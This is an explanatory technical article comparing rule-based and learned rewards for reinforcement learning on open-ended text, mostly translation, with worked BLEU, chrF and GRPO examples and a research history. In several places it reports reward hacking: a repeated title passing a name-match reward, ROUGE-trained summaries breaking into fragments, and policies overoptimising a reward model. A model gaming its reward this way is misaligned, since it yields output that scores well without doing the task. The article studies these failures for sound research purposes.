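# Deterministic and Learned Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Text

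## What are deterministic and learned rewards, and how does a model train on them?

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces an output, and a scoring procedure gives that output a number called the reward. An optimiser then changes the model's parameters to make outputs with high rewards more likely. Developers apply reinforcement learning to language models that have already learned to predict text from large collections of writing.

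For a school maths problem, a program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one. No such program exists for a translation, a letter or a story, so developers choose between two kinds of substitute. A deterministic reward is a score that a fixed, human-written procedure computes without trained parameters, for instance by searching for a string or counting shared words. A learned reward is the output of a second model trained on human or machine judgements of text. Translation is a good place to compare the two because researchers have built automatic translation scorers of both kinds.

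### One sentence, four translations

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Parametric Knowledge via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3, a family of open-weight language models from Alibaba, to translate names such as those of books, films and places. One of the English sentences to translate into Traditional Chinese was "What was the purpose of the Great Ming Code?" The code is the Ming dynasty's law book, and its established Chinese title is 大明律. Qwen3 translated the title piece by piece as 明朝法典, "Ming dynasty law code", before the training and as 大明律 afterward.

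The first two rows below are those two outputs. The other two are invented examples. One is a freer translation that is also correct, and the other repeats the title three times with no sentence around it. BLEU and chrF also need a reference, a text taken as a good answer. The reference here, also invented, is 制定大明律的目的是什麼 ("What was the purpose of drawing up the Great Ming Code?"). The scores leave out the question mark and count each Chinese character as a word.

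| Candidate | Literal sense | Contains the title | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 大明律的目的是什麼 | The Great Ming Code's purpose is what | yes | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 明朝法典的目的是什麼 | The Ming dynasty law code's purpose is what | no | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 大明律是為了什麼而制定的 | The Great Ming Code was drawn up for what | yes | 0 | 0.22 |
| 大明律大明律大明律 | Great Ming Code, three times | yes | 0 | 0.10 |

The string match is the simplest of these scorers. For each source sentence, Zhou and colleagues take a list of accepted names from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Their program lower-cases the names and the translation, removes accents, and returns 1 if the translation contains any accepted name and 0 otherwise. The full reward adds two gates, which are pass-or-fail checks. The output must follow a set format, and the translation may be at most twice as long as the average reference. An output that fails either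 gate gets 0, one that passes both gets 0.2, and one that passes both and contains an accepted name gets 1.2. Assuming the format is right, the piece-by-piece translation gets 0.2 and the other three get 1.2, including the useless repetition, which is short enough to pass the length gate.

An overlap metric compares the whole candidate with the reference. The best known is BLEU, from Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*. It works on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4 it computes a precision $p_n$, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A candidate could inflate that share by repeating a matching word, so the count has a cap: as Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, explain, an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference.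 Precision also favours short outputs, since a candidate of three safe words can match perfectly. A brevity penalty, BP, deals with that. With $c$ for the candidate's length and $r$ for the reference's,

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4}\tfrac{1}{4}\log p_n\Big),\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & c\le r\end{cases}$$

Every n-gram of the top candidate occurs in the reference, so all four precisions are 1. But the candidate has only nine characters and the reference has eleven, so the brevity penalty lowers its score to $e^{1-11/9}\approx 0.80$. The candidate with the wrong title has precisions of 7/10, 5/9, 4/8 and 3/7. Their geometric mean is 0.54, and the penalty for being one character short lowers the score to 0.49. All nine characters of the repetition occur in the reference, but the cap limits credit to three of them.

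BLEU scores the free translation too low. Nine of its twelve characters occur in the reference, but no run of four does. One zero among the precisions makes the whole product zero, so this correct translation scores the same as the repetition and well below the one with the wrong title. BLEU's designers computed it over a whole test set, adding up matches across sentences, which makes a zero unlikely. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each text, so when Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow general instructions with BLEU as the reward in *BLEUBERI*, they used a smoothed version that replaces such zeros with small values.

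chrF compares runs of characters instead of words, usually of lengths one to six. It averages the precision $P$ over those lengths, does the same for the recall $R$ (the share of the reference's runs that the candidate contains), and combines them:

$$\text{chrF} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With the usual $\beta=2$, chrF weights recall more than precision. Because it matches character sequences, it gives partial credit when two words share a stem but have different endings, which matters in languages such as Turkish or Finnish. In the example, chrF distinguishes the free translation from the repetition but still scores the wrong title above the free translation. ROUGE, an overlap metric common in summarization, also rewards recall of the reference's n-grams.

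### Scores that a model has learned

A neural metric replaces the count with a trained network. COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) takes the source, the candidate and the reference as input. A multilingual encoder, XLM-RoBERTa in the original version, converts them into vectors, or lists of numbers, written $s$, $h$ and $r$ respectively. Texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors, even across languages. COMET then computes the element-wise products $h\odot s$ and $h\odot r$ and the absolute differences $|h-s|$ and $|h-r|$. A small network takes these, along with $h$ and $r$, and returns one score. Training adjusts the parameters to minimise the average squared difference between that score and a human one.

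The meaning of the score depends on the human data used in training. Rei and colleagues trained one version on 173,000 translations, each labeled with how much editing a person had needed to correct it. They trained another on 12,000 translated customer-support messages in which annotators had marked errors, with weights of 1 for minor errors, 5 for major ones and 10 for critical ones. They trained a third on pairs of translations in which human raters had preferred one to the other. Training moves the vector of the preferred translation closer to those of the source and the reference than the other translation's vector is. Later metrics take the same approach, and one of them, XCOMET, also marks the spans of text that it classes as errors. Google's MetricX predicts an error score from 0 (best) to 25 (worst), so anyone who uses it as a reward must flip the sign.

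Some neural metrics score a translation against the source text instead of a reference translation, a method known as quality estimation. This matters for training because source sentences are plentiful and good human translations are expensive.

COMET's scores for the four candidates cannot be worked out by hand, but its construction suggests how it would rank them. The free translation should do well because it means the same as the reference, and rewarding such translations is COMET's main advantage over BLEU. The repetition should do badly. The wrong title may go unpenalised, because "Ming dynasty law code" is close in meaning to the correct title, COMET has no specific check for names, and the rest of the sentence is fluent. Zhou and colleagues report that COMET fails to penalise errors of this kind.

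Outside translation the usual learned reward is a reward model. It takes a prompt and a response, generally with no reference, and returns a number. People find it hard to grade an essay on an absolute scale and much easier to say which of two they prefer, so the training data consist of pairs. The link from pairs to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparison. If $R(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the formula puts the probability that people prefer $y_A$ to $y_B$ at

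$$P(y_A \succ y_B) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_A)-R(x,y_B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, a survey whose opening chapter sets out the methods for language models, give the matching loss. With $y_w$ for the response people chose and $y_l$ for the other, it comes down to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big)$$

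When the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the pair adds 0.69 to the loss. If the chosen response leads by 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it leads by 3, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt would not change it. A reward of 4.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

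An LLM judge is a general language model instructed to grade a text or choose between two, and it needs no special training for this. It can work with or without a reference, and developers can give it a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria. A strong judge would reject the repetition and accept the free translation. Whether it caught the wrong title would depend on whether the Chinese name of the code came up. Zhou and colleagues print the reasoning in which Qwen3 concluded that 明朝法典 was accurate before producing the wrong title, so the same model might well have accepted that title as a judge.

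### Repeatable, untrained, valid

A scorer can be repeatable, free of trained parameters, or valid without having the other two properties, though discussions of rewards often conflate the three. A repeatable scorer always gives the same text the same score. A scorer with no trained parameters follows a procedure that a person wrote in full and can read. A valid scorer gives higher scores to better texts.

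Developers fix a frozen reward model's parameters before they start training the policy, so it gives the same prompt and response the same score every time, apart from small rounding differences between machines. In the mathematical sense, it is as deterministic as BLEU. An LLM judge that samples its answer at random may score the same text 7 and then 8. A reward with no trained parameters can also be unrepeatable. For example, one control in Chang and colleagues' experiments was a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1.

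| Scorer | Repeatable | Trained parameters | Compares with |
|---|---|---|---|
| String match | yes | none | a list of accepted strings |
| BLEU, chrF, ROUGE | yes, with fixed settings | none | a reference |
| COMET | yes, once frozen | yes | source and reference |
| Quality estimation | yes, once frozen | yes | source only |
| Reward model | yes, once frozen | yes | prompt only |
| LLM judge | only with random sampling off | yes | whatever the instruction supplies |

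A BLEU score depends on settings such as the tokeniser, a rule for dividing text into words. A common tokeniser divides only at spaces and punctuation. Chinese has no spaces between words, so this tokeniser treats each of the four candidates as a single long word that doesn't match the reference, and all four score zero before smoothing. Chang and colleagues used this kind of tokeniser and note that it may handle such languages poorly. A formula without trained parameters can also depend on a model indirectly, if a language model wrote the reference.

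The table has no column for validity, because measuring it requires comparing a scorer's results with human judgement on the kind of text being scored. Even a narrow rule can disagree with that judgement. Papineni and colleagues tested an early relative of the name match on the work of professional translators. Their rule looked for exact names after lower-casing and removing accents. Two professionals agreed on the names about 80% of the time when translating from Romance languages, and about 60% when translating from Arabic and Chinese. The rule was therefore perfectly repeatable but marked a good deal of competent work as wrong. A list of alternative names, such as the one from Wikidata, reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

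The word "verifiable" adds to the confusion because papers use it differently. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) became the standard name for training in which a checker scores the output, either by comparing final answers in maths or by running unit tests (small programs that run the model's code and check its results). Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, distinguishes training against a learned judge from training against a program. Chang and colleagues call BLEU a verifiable reward because a program computes it. Wu and colleagues define verifiable rewards as deterministic and checkable by program, but they include a threshold on the similarity score from CLIP, a trained network that compares images with captions. By that standard, a threshold on COMET would also be verifiable, and the term would cover nearly every reward.

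It is more useful to keep the terms separate. Here, a "deterministic" reward is a fixed procedure written by people, with no trained parameters. A "learned" reward comes from a trained model, such as COMET, a reward model or an LLM judge, even if its scores are repeatable. "RLVR" refers to cases where the checker can determine whether the output did what the task asked. BLEU is therefore a deterministic reward but a poor example of a verifiable one, because a program can verify that two texts share 40% of their words without verifying that the translation is correct. The name match verifies that an accepted name is present but doesn't check the rest of the sentence.

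### From scores to a changed model

Each of these scorers returns only a number, which the training algorithm has to convert into changes to the policy's parameters. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook on training from human feedback, Lambert reduces the common methods to a product of two factors. The first is the direction in which to move the parameters to make a given output more likely. The second is a number for how good the output was. The output becomes more likely if this number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

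The raw reward works poorly as the second factor because if every translation scores between 0.7 and 0.9, every one would count as good. The factor should instead measure how much better or worse an output did than the policy normally does on that prompt, a quantity called the advantage. An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), estimates the normal level with an additional network, often as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops that network and compares several outputs for the same prompt with one another. One training step goes as follows.

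1. The policy writes $G$ different outputs for one prompt. Zhou and colleagues used 16.
2. The scorer gives each output a reward, $R_1,\dots,R_G$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average $\mu$ from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_R$, which measures how far the rewards spread around the average. The result is the advantage, $A_i=(R_i-\mu)/\sigma_R$.
4. Every token (word or piece of a word) in an output receives that output's advantage. The optimiser raises the probability of tokens from outputs above the average and lowers it for those below.
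5. Two restraints, clipping and the KL penalty, keep the policy from changing too far.

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company whose researchers introduced GRPO, writes the quantity to maximise for each prompt as the average over the group of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

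Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of output $i$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The clip function limits this ratio to a range around 1. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, making an output with a positive advantage more than 20% more likely does not increase the objective further, so a single lucky sample cannot move the policy far in one step.

Clipping limits each step, but thousands of small steps can still lead a long way. The KL penalty limits the total distance. Before training starts, developers store a frozen copy of the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the formula. (Papers call it the reference model; it has nothing to do with a reference translation.) The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the two:

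$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

To measure the distance between the current policy and the frozen copy, we sample texts from the current policy, compute how many times more likely each is under the current policy than under the frozen copy, and average the logarithms of these ratios. A text that has become twice as likely contributes 0.69, and one whose probability hasn't changed contributes zero. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly this distance is penalized. PPO usually includes the penalty in the reward token by token, while standard GRPO subtracts it separately, as above.

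The KL penalty is used because the learned reward can't be fully trusted. Its scores are most reliable on the kind of text it was trained on, and a policy that moves away from such text can produce writing that scores well but reads badly, which is called overoptimisation. The penalty is crude because it is the same for a real improvement and an exploit at equal distance. Zhou and colleagues have no KL term in their objective and rely instead on clipping, the two gates and the rule itself.

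The third step deserves a closer look, because it treats the two kinds of reward very differently. Take four translations of one sentence under the name-match reward, two with the name and two without. The rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 1.2 and 1.2. Their average is 0.7, their standard deviation 0.5, and the advantages come out as −1, −1, +1 and +1. Now take four translations that a neural metric scores at 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 and 0.84. The average is 0.825 and the standard deviation about 0.011. The advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. (These figures divide by the number of outputs when computing the standard deviation, as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, do. Software that divides by one less gives slightly smaller advantages.)

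The rewards in the second group are about 45 times closer together, but they push the policy nearly as hard, with an average advantage size of 0.89, against 1 in the first group. The top translation, only 0.015 above the average, gets a larger advantage than a translation that got the name right in a group where half got it wrong. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, only the sign of the difference matters. Scores of 0.8200 and 0.8201 then produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1.

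If the metric's small differences reflect quality, this is useful because the policy can keep improving when all its translations are already decent. If they are random error, much of the effect should cancel over many prompts. Consistent error is more worrying. Suppose a scorer tends to rate longer sentences 0.01 higher. In a group whose translations are otherwise equally good, the division turns that small bias into a full-strength training signal, and the same thing happens in the next group.

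The same arithmetic applies to deterministic rewards. The four candidates for the Great Ming Code have rewards of 1.2, 0.2, 1.2 and 1.2, which give advantages of +0.58, −1.73, +0.58 and +0.58. The meaningless repetition gets the same advantage as the two good translations. A group in which one output breaks the format and none contains the name has rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. This gives the same values, with −1.73 for the broken output and +0.58 for each of the others. The base reward of 0.2 therefore matters despite its size, and it provides the only training signal when no output in the group has the name.

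A rule with few possible values also produces many ties. When all the outputs in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, Bay and Yearick put the chance of such a tie in a group of $G$ outputs at $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For a name that the policy gets right one time in twenty, and groups of 16, that is 44%. They calculate the same share for groups of eight over Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems. Scores with many decimal places almost never tie, so the policy can learn from nearly every prompt with a neural metric, but part of this apparent benefit comes from differences too small to trust.

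One remedy is to leave out the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") does. The advantages in the example are then −0.5 and +0.5 for the name match, and between −0.015 and +0.015 for the neural metric, so the small differences stay small. However, the scale of the reward matters again, so a developer who mixes two scorers has to set their weights more carefully. Leaving out the division also doesn't help when a scorer's large differences are wrong.

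### What makes text open-ended

A maths problem may have a hundred correct derivations, but they all end in the same number, so a program that checks the number checks most of what is required. Open-ended text has many good answers with no such shared endpoint, and no complete checker exists for them. Chang and colleagues point out that many instructions, including creative writing tasks, have no single correct answer. Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, the preface to a 2026 reference book on verifiable rewards, calls writing "extremely unverifiable".

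How much of a text a program can check varies by task. A translation must keep the meaning of its source, which rules out most possible sentences but still leaves dozens of good ones. In a 200-word letter of complaint, a program can test things such as the length and the customer's name, but not whether the letter would persuade anyone. A short story may have almost nothing to test beyond its length and language. Partial checkers are useful in all of these cases, but what they miss usually includes what the reader cares about most.

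## Why were word-overlap rewards tried first, dropped, and then taken up again?

Word overlap was one of the first partial checkers researchers used as a reward for neural text generation, mainly because they already used it to evaluate their systems. In 2015, neural translation models learned by predicting each next word of a human translation, and developers then evaluated them with the word-overlap score BLEU, which had played no part in training. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) described two problems with this approach. The first, which they called exposure bias, is that the model always continues correct human text during training but continues its own words in use, so one early mistake can spoil everything after it. The second is that the training loss scores one word at a time, whereas BLEU scores the whole output.

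Developers can't simply put BLEU into the loss. Ordinary training depends on knowing how the loss responds to a tiny change in each parameter, and a count of matching words doesn't respond smoothly. Reinforcement learning needs only the score. If $r(y)$ is the score of output $y$ for source $x$, the aim is to maximise the expected reward:

$$R(\theta)=\sum_{y}P_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y)$$

*Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with three candidate translations, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.50. Changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 raises the expected reward to 0.83.

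### The first gains

Ranzato and colleagues used REINFORCE, an older algorithm, and computed the advantage of one sampled output at a time. Training never converged when they started from a randomly initialised model. With a vocabulary of some 10,000 words, random sentences almost never resemble the reference, so there is little to reinforce. Their solution, MIXER, began with ordinary next-word training. It then applied reinforcement learning to the last two or three words of each sentence and extended that span backward in stages until it covered the whole sentence.

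Using BLEU as the reward raised BLEU scores from 17.74 to 20.73 on German-to-English subtitles of TED talks. On news headlines, using ROUGE-2 (overlap of word pairs) as the reward raised ROUGE-2 from 13.01 to 16.22. A comparison method that mixed the model's own words into its training input, but never used the metric, reached 20.12 on translation, so much of the translation gain may have come from reducing exposure bias and not from BLEU. The same method scored only 12.18 on headlines, so the metric probably mattered more there. But the headline gain did not extend to BLEU, where the model trained on ROUGE scored 5.80, below the 8.16 of the model without reinforcement learning.

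Shen and colleagues sampled up to 100 translations per sentence, added the reference to the sample, and shifted probability toward the candidates with higher BLEU. The largest gain was on a Chinese-to-English test set, where BLEU rose from 33.73 to 40.93. English-to-French rose only from 29.88 to 31.30, and English-to-German from 16.45 to 18.02. They suggest that the Chinese-to-English gain was larger because the Chinese data had four references per sentence instead of one, and because Chinese is more distant from English than French or German are.

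Other evidence suggests that these improvements were real. Training on BLEU also reduced TER, which counts the edits needed to turn an output into the reference, from 60.85 to 53.48 on the Chinese validation set. Training on TER itself reduced it slightly less, to 53.83. In a small blind test, two people compared 100 pairs of translations and preferred the BLEU-trained model's version in about 54% of cases and the original model's in about 23%.

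### Higher scores without better text

Google tried the method on a much stronger system. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) used a variant of BLEU called GLEU as the reward, because BLEU behaves badly on single sentences. GLEU pools all runs of one to four words, computes precision and recall, and takes the lower. With GLEU, the free translation of the Great Ming Code sentence would get 0.33 instead of zero, but the version with the wrong title would still score higher, at 0.50. The training subtracted the average reward of 15 sampled translations from each translation's reward, much as GRPO later did.

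After reinforcement learning, the average BLEU of single models rose from 38.95 to 39.92 for English to French and fell from 24.67 to 24.60 for English to German. Google also combined eight French models into one system, which scored 40.35 without reinforcement learning and 41.16 with it. Human raters scored both versions of this system on 500 sentences, using a scale from 0 to 6. The version without reinforcement learning averaged 4.46 and the version with it 4.44, while human translations averaged 4.82.

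The report offers three possible explanations: too few sentences, a BLEU gain too small for people to notice, or a mismatch between BLEU and quality. The result doesn't show that the training did harm. It is also compatible with Shen and colleagues' finding, because a gain of seven points on a weak system is easier to notice than a gain of 0.8 on a strong one. Still, Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data because of this doubt.

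The damage was visible in summarization. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) trained a model on 287,113 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the generated summary and the reference summary, with gaps allowed. Training reinforced a sampled summary if it scored higher than the summary the model produced by always choosing its most likely next word. Five people then rated each summary of 100 articles from 1 to 10.

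| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE score wrote the least readable summaries. One summary of a Formula One article began well but broke down into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." It scored 50.00 in ROUGE-1, while the summary from the model trained without reinforcement learning scored 41.58. Fragments like these can contain words from the reference summary without forming a sentence.

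Combining the reward with next-word prediction solved the problem, and raters scored this model highest on both counts. The next-word loss kept the output close to human writing, which is roughly what the KL penalty does in later methods. ROUGE could therefore be used as a reward, but only alongside something that kept the language intact.

### Did the reward matter at all?

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, questioned whether even the gains in BLEU came from the BLEU reward. They trained a German-to-English model using REINFORCE with the BLEU reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

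A constant reward contains no information about quality, and its average effect on the model is zero, but most individual updates can still push in the same direction. Suppose a model gives two possible next words probabilities of 60% and 40%. Sampling the more likely word raises its internal score by 0.4 units, and sampling the other word lowers that score by 0.6. The average change is $0.6\times0.4-0.4\times0.6=0$, yet six updates in ten strengthen the more likely word.

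Choshen and colleagues simulated single updates on 10,000 word distributions taken from a real translation model. The great majority of updates increased the total probability of the ten likeliest words. They called this the peakiness effect and noted earlier evidence that more concentrated distributions can improve generated text even when the model has learned nothing new. In their translation model, average entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, fell from 3.45 to 2.82 after the BLEU training.

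They also argued that the method was too slow to correct most mistakes. In another simulation, the reward was 2 for the right word, 1 for the ten words that started out most likely, and 0 for all others. After 100,000 steps, the right word had become the most likely only if it had started in second place. In the real model, when the top choice was wrong, the right word ranked fourth or lower about half the time. If the simulation is a good guide, reinforcement learning can raise a word that the model already ranks near the top but can do little when the right word starts further down.

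Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied with an experiment that used BLEU rewards to train two models on TED talks, with three runs per setting. One model had already trained on the talks, while the other had trained on WMT15, a general translation collection, and so had something new to learn.

| Further training on the talks | BLEU, model already trained on talks | BLEU, model trained on WMT15 |
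|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, one sample | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus a running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |

The constant reward didn't help either model. It lowered the WMT15 model's scores at the usual learning rate, and a lower rate gave an average gain of only 0.09. Informative rewards improved the first model by about half a point and the second by up to 6.7. The gains also didn't correspond to how much the distribution sharpened. Rescaling the rewards so that some were negative raised BLEU but made the distribution slightly less peaked than the plain method did.

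Kiegeland and Kreutzer make a good case that the reward matters when the model has something to learn from it. Their reply also suggests that Choshen and colleagues saw so little effect because their model had already trained on the dataset they used for reinforcement learning. The disputed gain was only 0.4 points, and effects other than the reward can fully account for a gain of about that size. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, likewise reports that reinforcement learning struggled to improve strong systems that had also trained on back-translation, which makes extra training pairs by machine-translating target-language text into the source language. But Kiegeland and Kreutzer measured success in BLEU, so their experiment leaves open Google's question of whether readers would notice the improvement.

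### Rewards from human preferences

Meanwhile, other researchers looked for better scores to train on. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) reused the human ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected. Scores based on question answering matched those ratings better than ROUGE did, for both readability and relevance. According to *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), a history and critique of the field, metrics that compare meaning instead of words greatly reduced reward hacking (raising the reward by exploiting its flaws).

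In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained reward models directly on them. They then used these models to train policies with PPO and a KL penalty. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate references. Some of the advantage came from the trained policies writing longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the preference for a 6.7-billion-parameter policy by about five points, to roughly 65%.

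Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with the reward models using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N summaries and a scorer picks the best. A larger N means stronger optimization for the scorer's preferences. As N grew, human approval of ROUGE's picks peaked earlier, and at a much lower level, than approval of the reward models' picks. Overlap with a reference also became less informative as the summaries improved. ROUGE agreed with the human labelers on about 57% of pairs from the imitation-trained models, but on only about 50%, the level of chance, of pairs from the policy trained with human feedback. The reward models agreed with the labelers on 62% of those latter pairs.

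This is strong evidence against ROUGE for summarization, but it has two limits. Best-of-N can only choose among texts the model already writes, so the experiment doesn't show what full reinforcement learning on ROUGE would have produced. Gehrmann also points out that the comparison left out the meaning-based metrics available by then, which would have been harder to beat.

The reward models also had faults. When Stiennon and colleagues loosened the KL penalty on policies trained against an early version, summaries first improved and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The method also took thousands of hours of labeling, and training the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days. Even so, learned rewards became the usual choice for general-purpose assistants, whose users ask for many things that no reference text covers.

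### The return of fixed rules

Deterministic rewards came back in mathematics rather than translation. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for turning a pretrained language model into an assistant, introduced the name RLVR. RLVR keeps the training objective used with human feedback but replaces the reward model with a function that checks whether the output is correct. *Tulu 3* applied it with PPO to maths problems and to instructions with checkable requirements, and reported gains on maths tests with other abilities maintained. Earlier work, which *Tulu 3* credits, had already done the same for maths alone. The recipe still trained on learned preferences, in a stage before RLVR.

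*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) relied on rules far more heavily. The first version, R1-Zero, started from the DeepSeek-V3 base model and used GRPO with rewards only for a correct answer and the right format. The stated reason for avoiding neural reward models was reward hacking, since a policy has more chances to find shortcuts the longer it trains against a model's scores.

The finished R1 used both rule-based and learned rewards. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, the model's first round of reinforcement learning used rules for accuracy, format and consistent language. A later round kept the rules for reasoning tasks and added learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety. The survey argues that this was feasible only because the model's reasoning was by then well established. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that a reliable reward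 is hard to build for some tasks. R1's success therefore supported using rules where a program can check the answer, but it did not directly support using BLEU.

### What had changed by 2025

The success of these rules made it reasonable to try word overlap again, as Chang and colleagues did for general instructions. BLEU's formula had not changed since 2002, but the conditions for using it had improved.

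One change was that training started from stronger models. Ranzato and colleagues' translation network had a single recurrent layer of 256 units. A large pretrained language model already produces fluent and often correct text, so a group of its outputs is likely to include some worth reinforcing. If Choshen and colleagues were right that reinforcement learning mostly helps where a model is already close to the right answer, a pretrained model has more to gain because it is close more often. It may also have trained on few references for the task, which makes it more like Kiegeland and Kreutzer's WMT15 model than the one that had already trained on the talks.

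References had also become much easier to get. Earlier researchers depended on existing human translations and summaries, usually one per source text, and most everyday instructions had no reference at all. By 2025 a strong language model could write a good answer, or several different ones, to almost any prompt. Shen and colleagues found larger gains with four references, which suggests that variety may help, though they couldn't separate its effect from that of the language pair.

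Finally, GRPO had made it standard to compare samples within a group. Google had already done this with 15 samples, and in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiment, comparing five samples gained about 4.5 points more than the plain one-sample method. Group comparison also removes the effect that Choshen and colleagues found with a constant reward, because tied rewards give zero advantages. Sharpening can still occur when rewards differ for reasons unrelated to quality, so the equivalent control for GRPO is a random reward.

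## How closely does each kind of score track human judgement?

Group comparison turns any consistent difference between scores into a training signal, so a reward helps only if it ranks the outputs for a prompt roughly as readers would. Researchers test this by scoring texts that people have already rated and measuring agreement at two levels. At the system level, they average a metric's scores for each translation system over a test set and check whether the averages rank the systems as people do. At the segment level, they compare the metric's scores for single sentences or paragraphs with the human ratings. Random errors mostly cancel in an average over hundreds of texts but remain in each single score. Reinforcement learning uses single scores, so it needs agreement at the segment level.

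The scorer that best ranks whole translation systems may not be the best at scoring single segments. WMT, the annual conference on machine translation, runs a task in which automatic scorers compete to match human ratings. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report that large language models did well at ranking systems, while baseline metrics that use a reference did better on single segments. For the 2026 round, *Hy-MT3* (2026) quotes results for the overlap metric chrF. It reached 0.890 on a measure of agreement with human judgements about pairs of systems, and its score differences on single segments correlated at 0.601 with the human ones. The two measures have different scales, but both show that even a simple character count carries information about quality.

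### What overlap metrics get wrong

In the Great Ming Code example, a correct paraphrase scored below a translation with the wrong title. An analysis of Serbian in Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, suggests how much good translations normally differ. The systems translated the same English texts into Serbian twice, once in Latin script and once in Cyrillic. The scripts correspond almost letter for letter, so the analyst converted the Cyrillic versions and counted the word pairs they shared with the Latin ones. The overlap was about 75% for Gemini and GPT and about 60% for Shy-hunyuan-MT, a smaller specialised system. A manual check found no systematic difference in quality between the versions. If one version had been the reference, a quarter or more of the other's word pairs would not have matched it, even though the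 translation was no worse.

Overlap metrics also treat the reference as the best possible answer, which it often isn't. At WMT25, professional human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had them. For English to Russian, raters gave the human translation 70.5 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.4. An overlap metric using that human translation as its reference would penalize every departure from it, including improvements. Better references reduce this problem, and Chang and colleagues found that BLEU agreed with users' preferences in general chat about as well as reward models did.

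The dependence on surface form goes beyond the tokeniser problem described earlier. Computers store Latin and Cyrillic letters as different characters, so chrF would give a good Serbian translation in the wrong script a score near zero. One WMT25 system wrote about 96% of its words in Latin script when the task called for Cyrillic. Using the wrong script was a single, real error, but chrF would penalise it as if almost every word were mistranslated.

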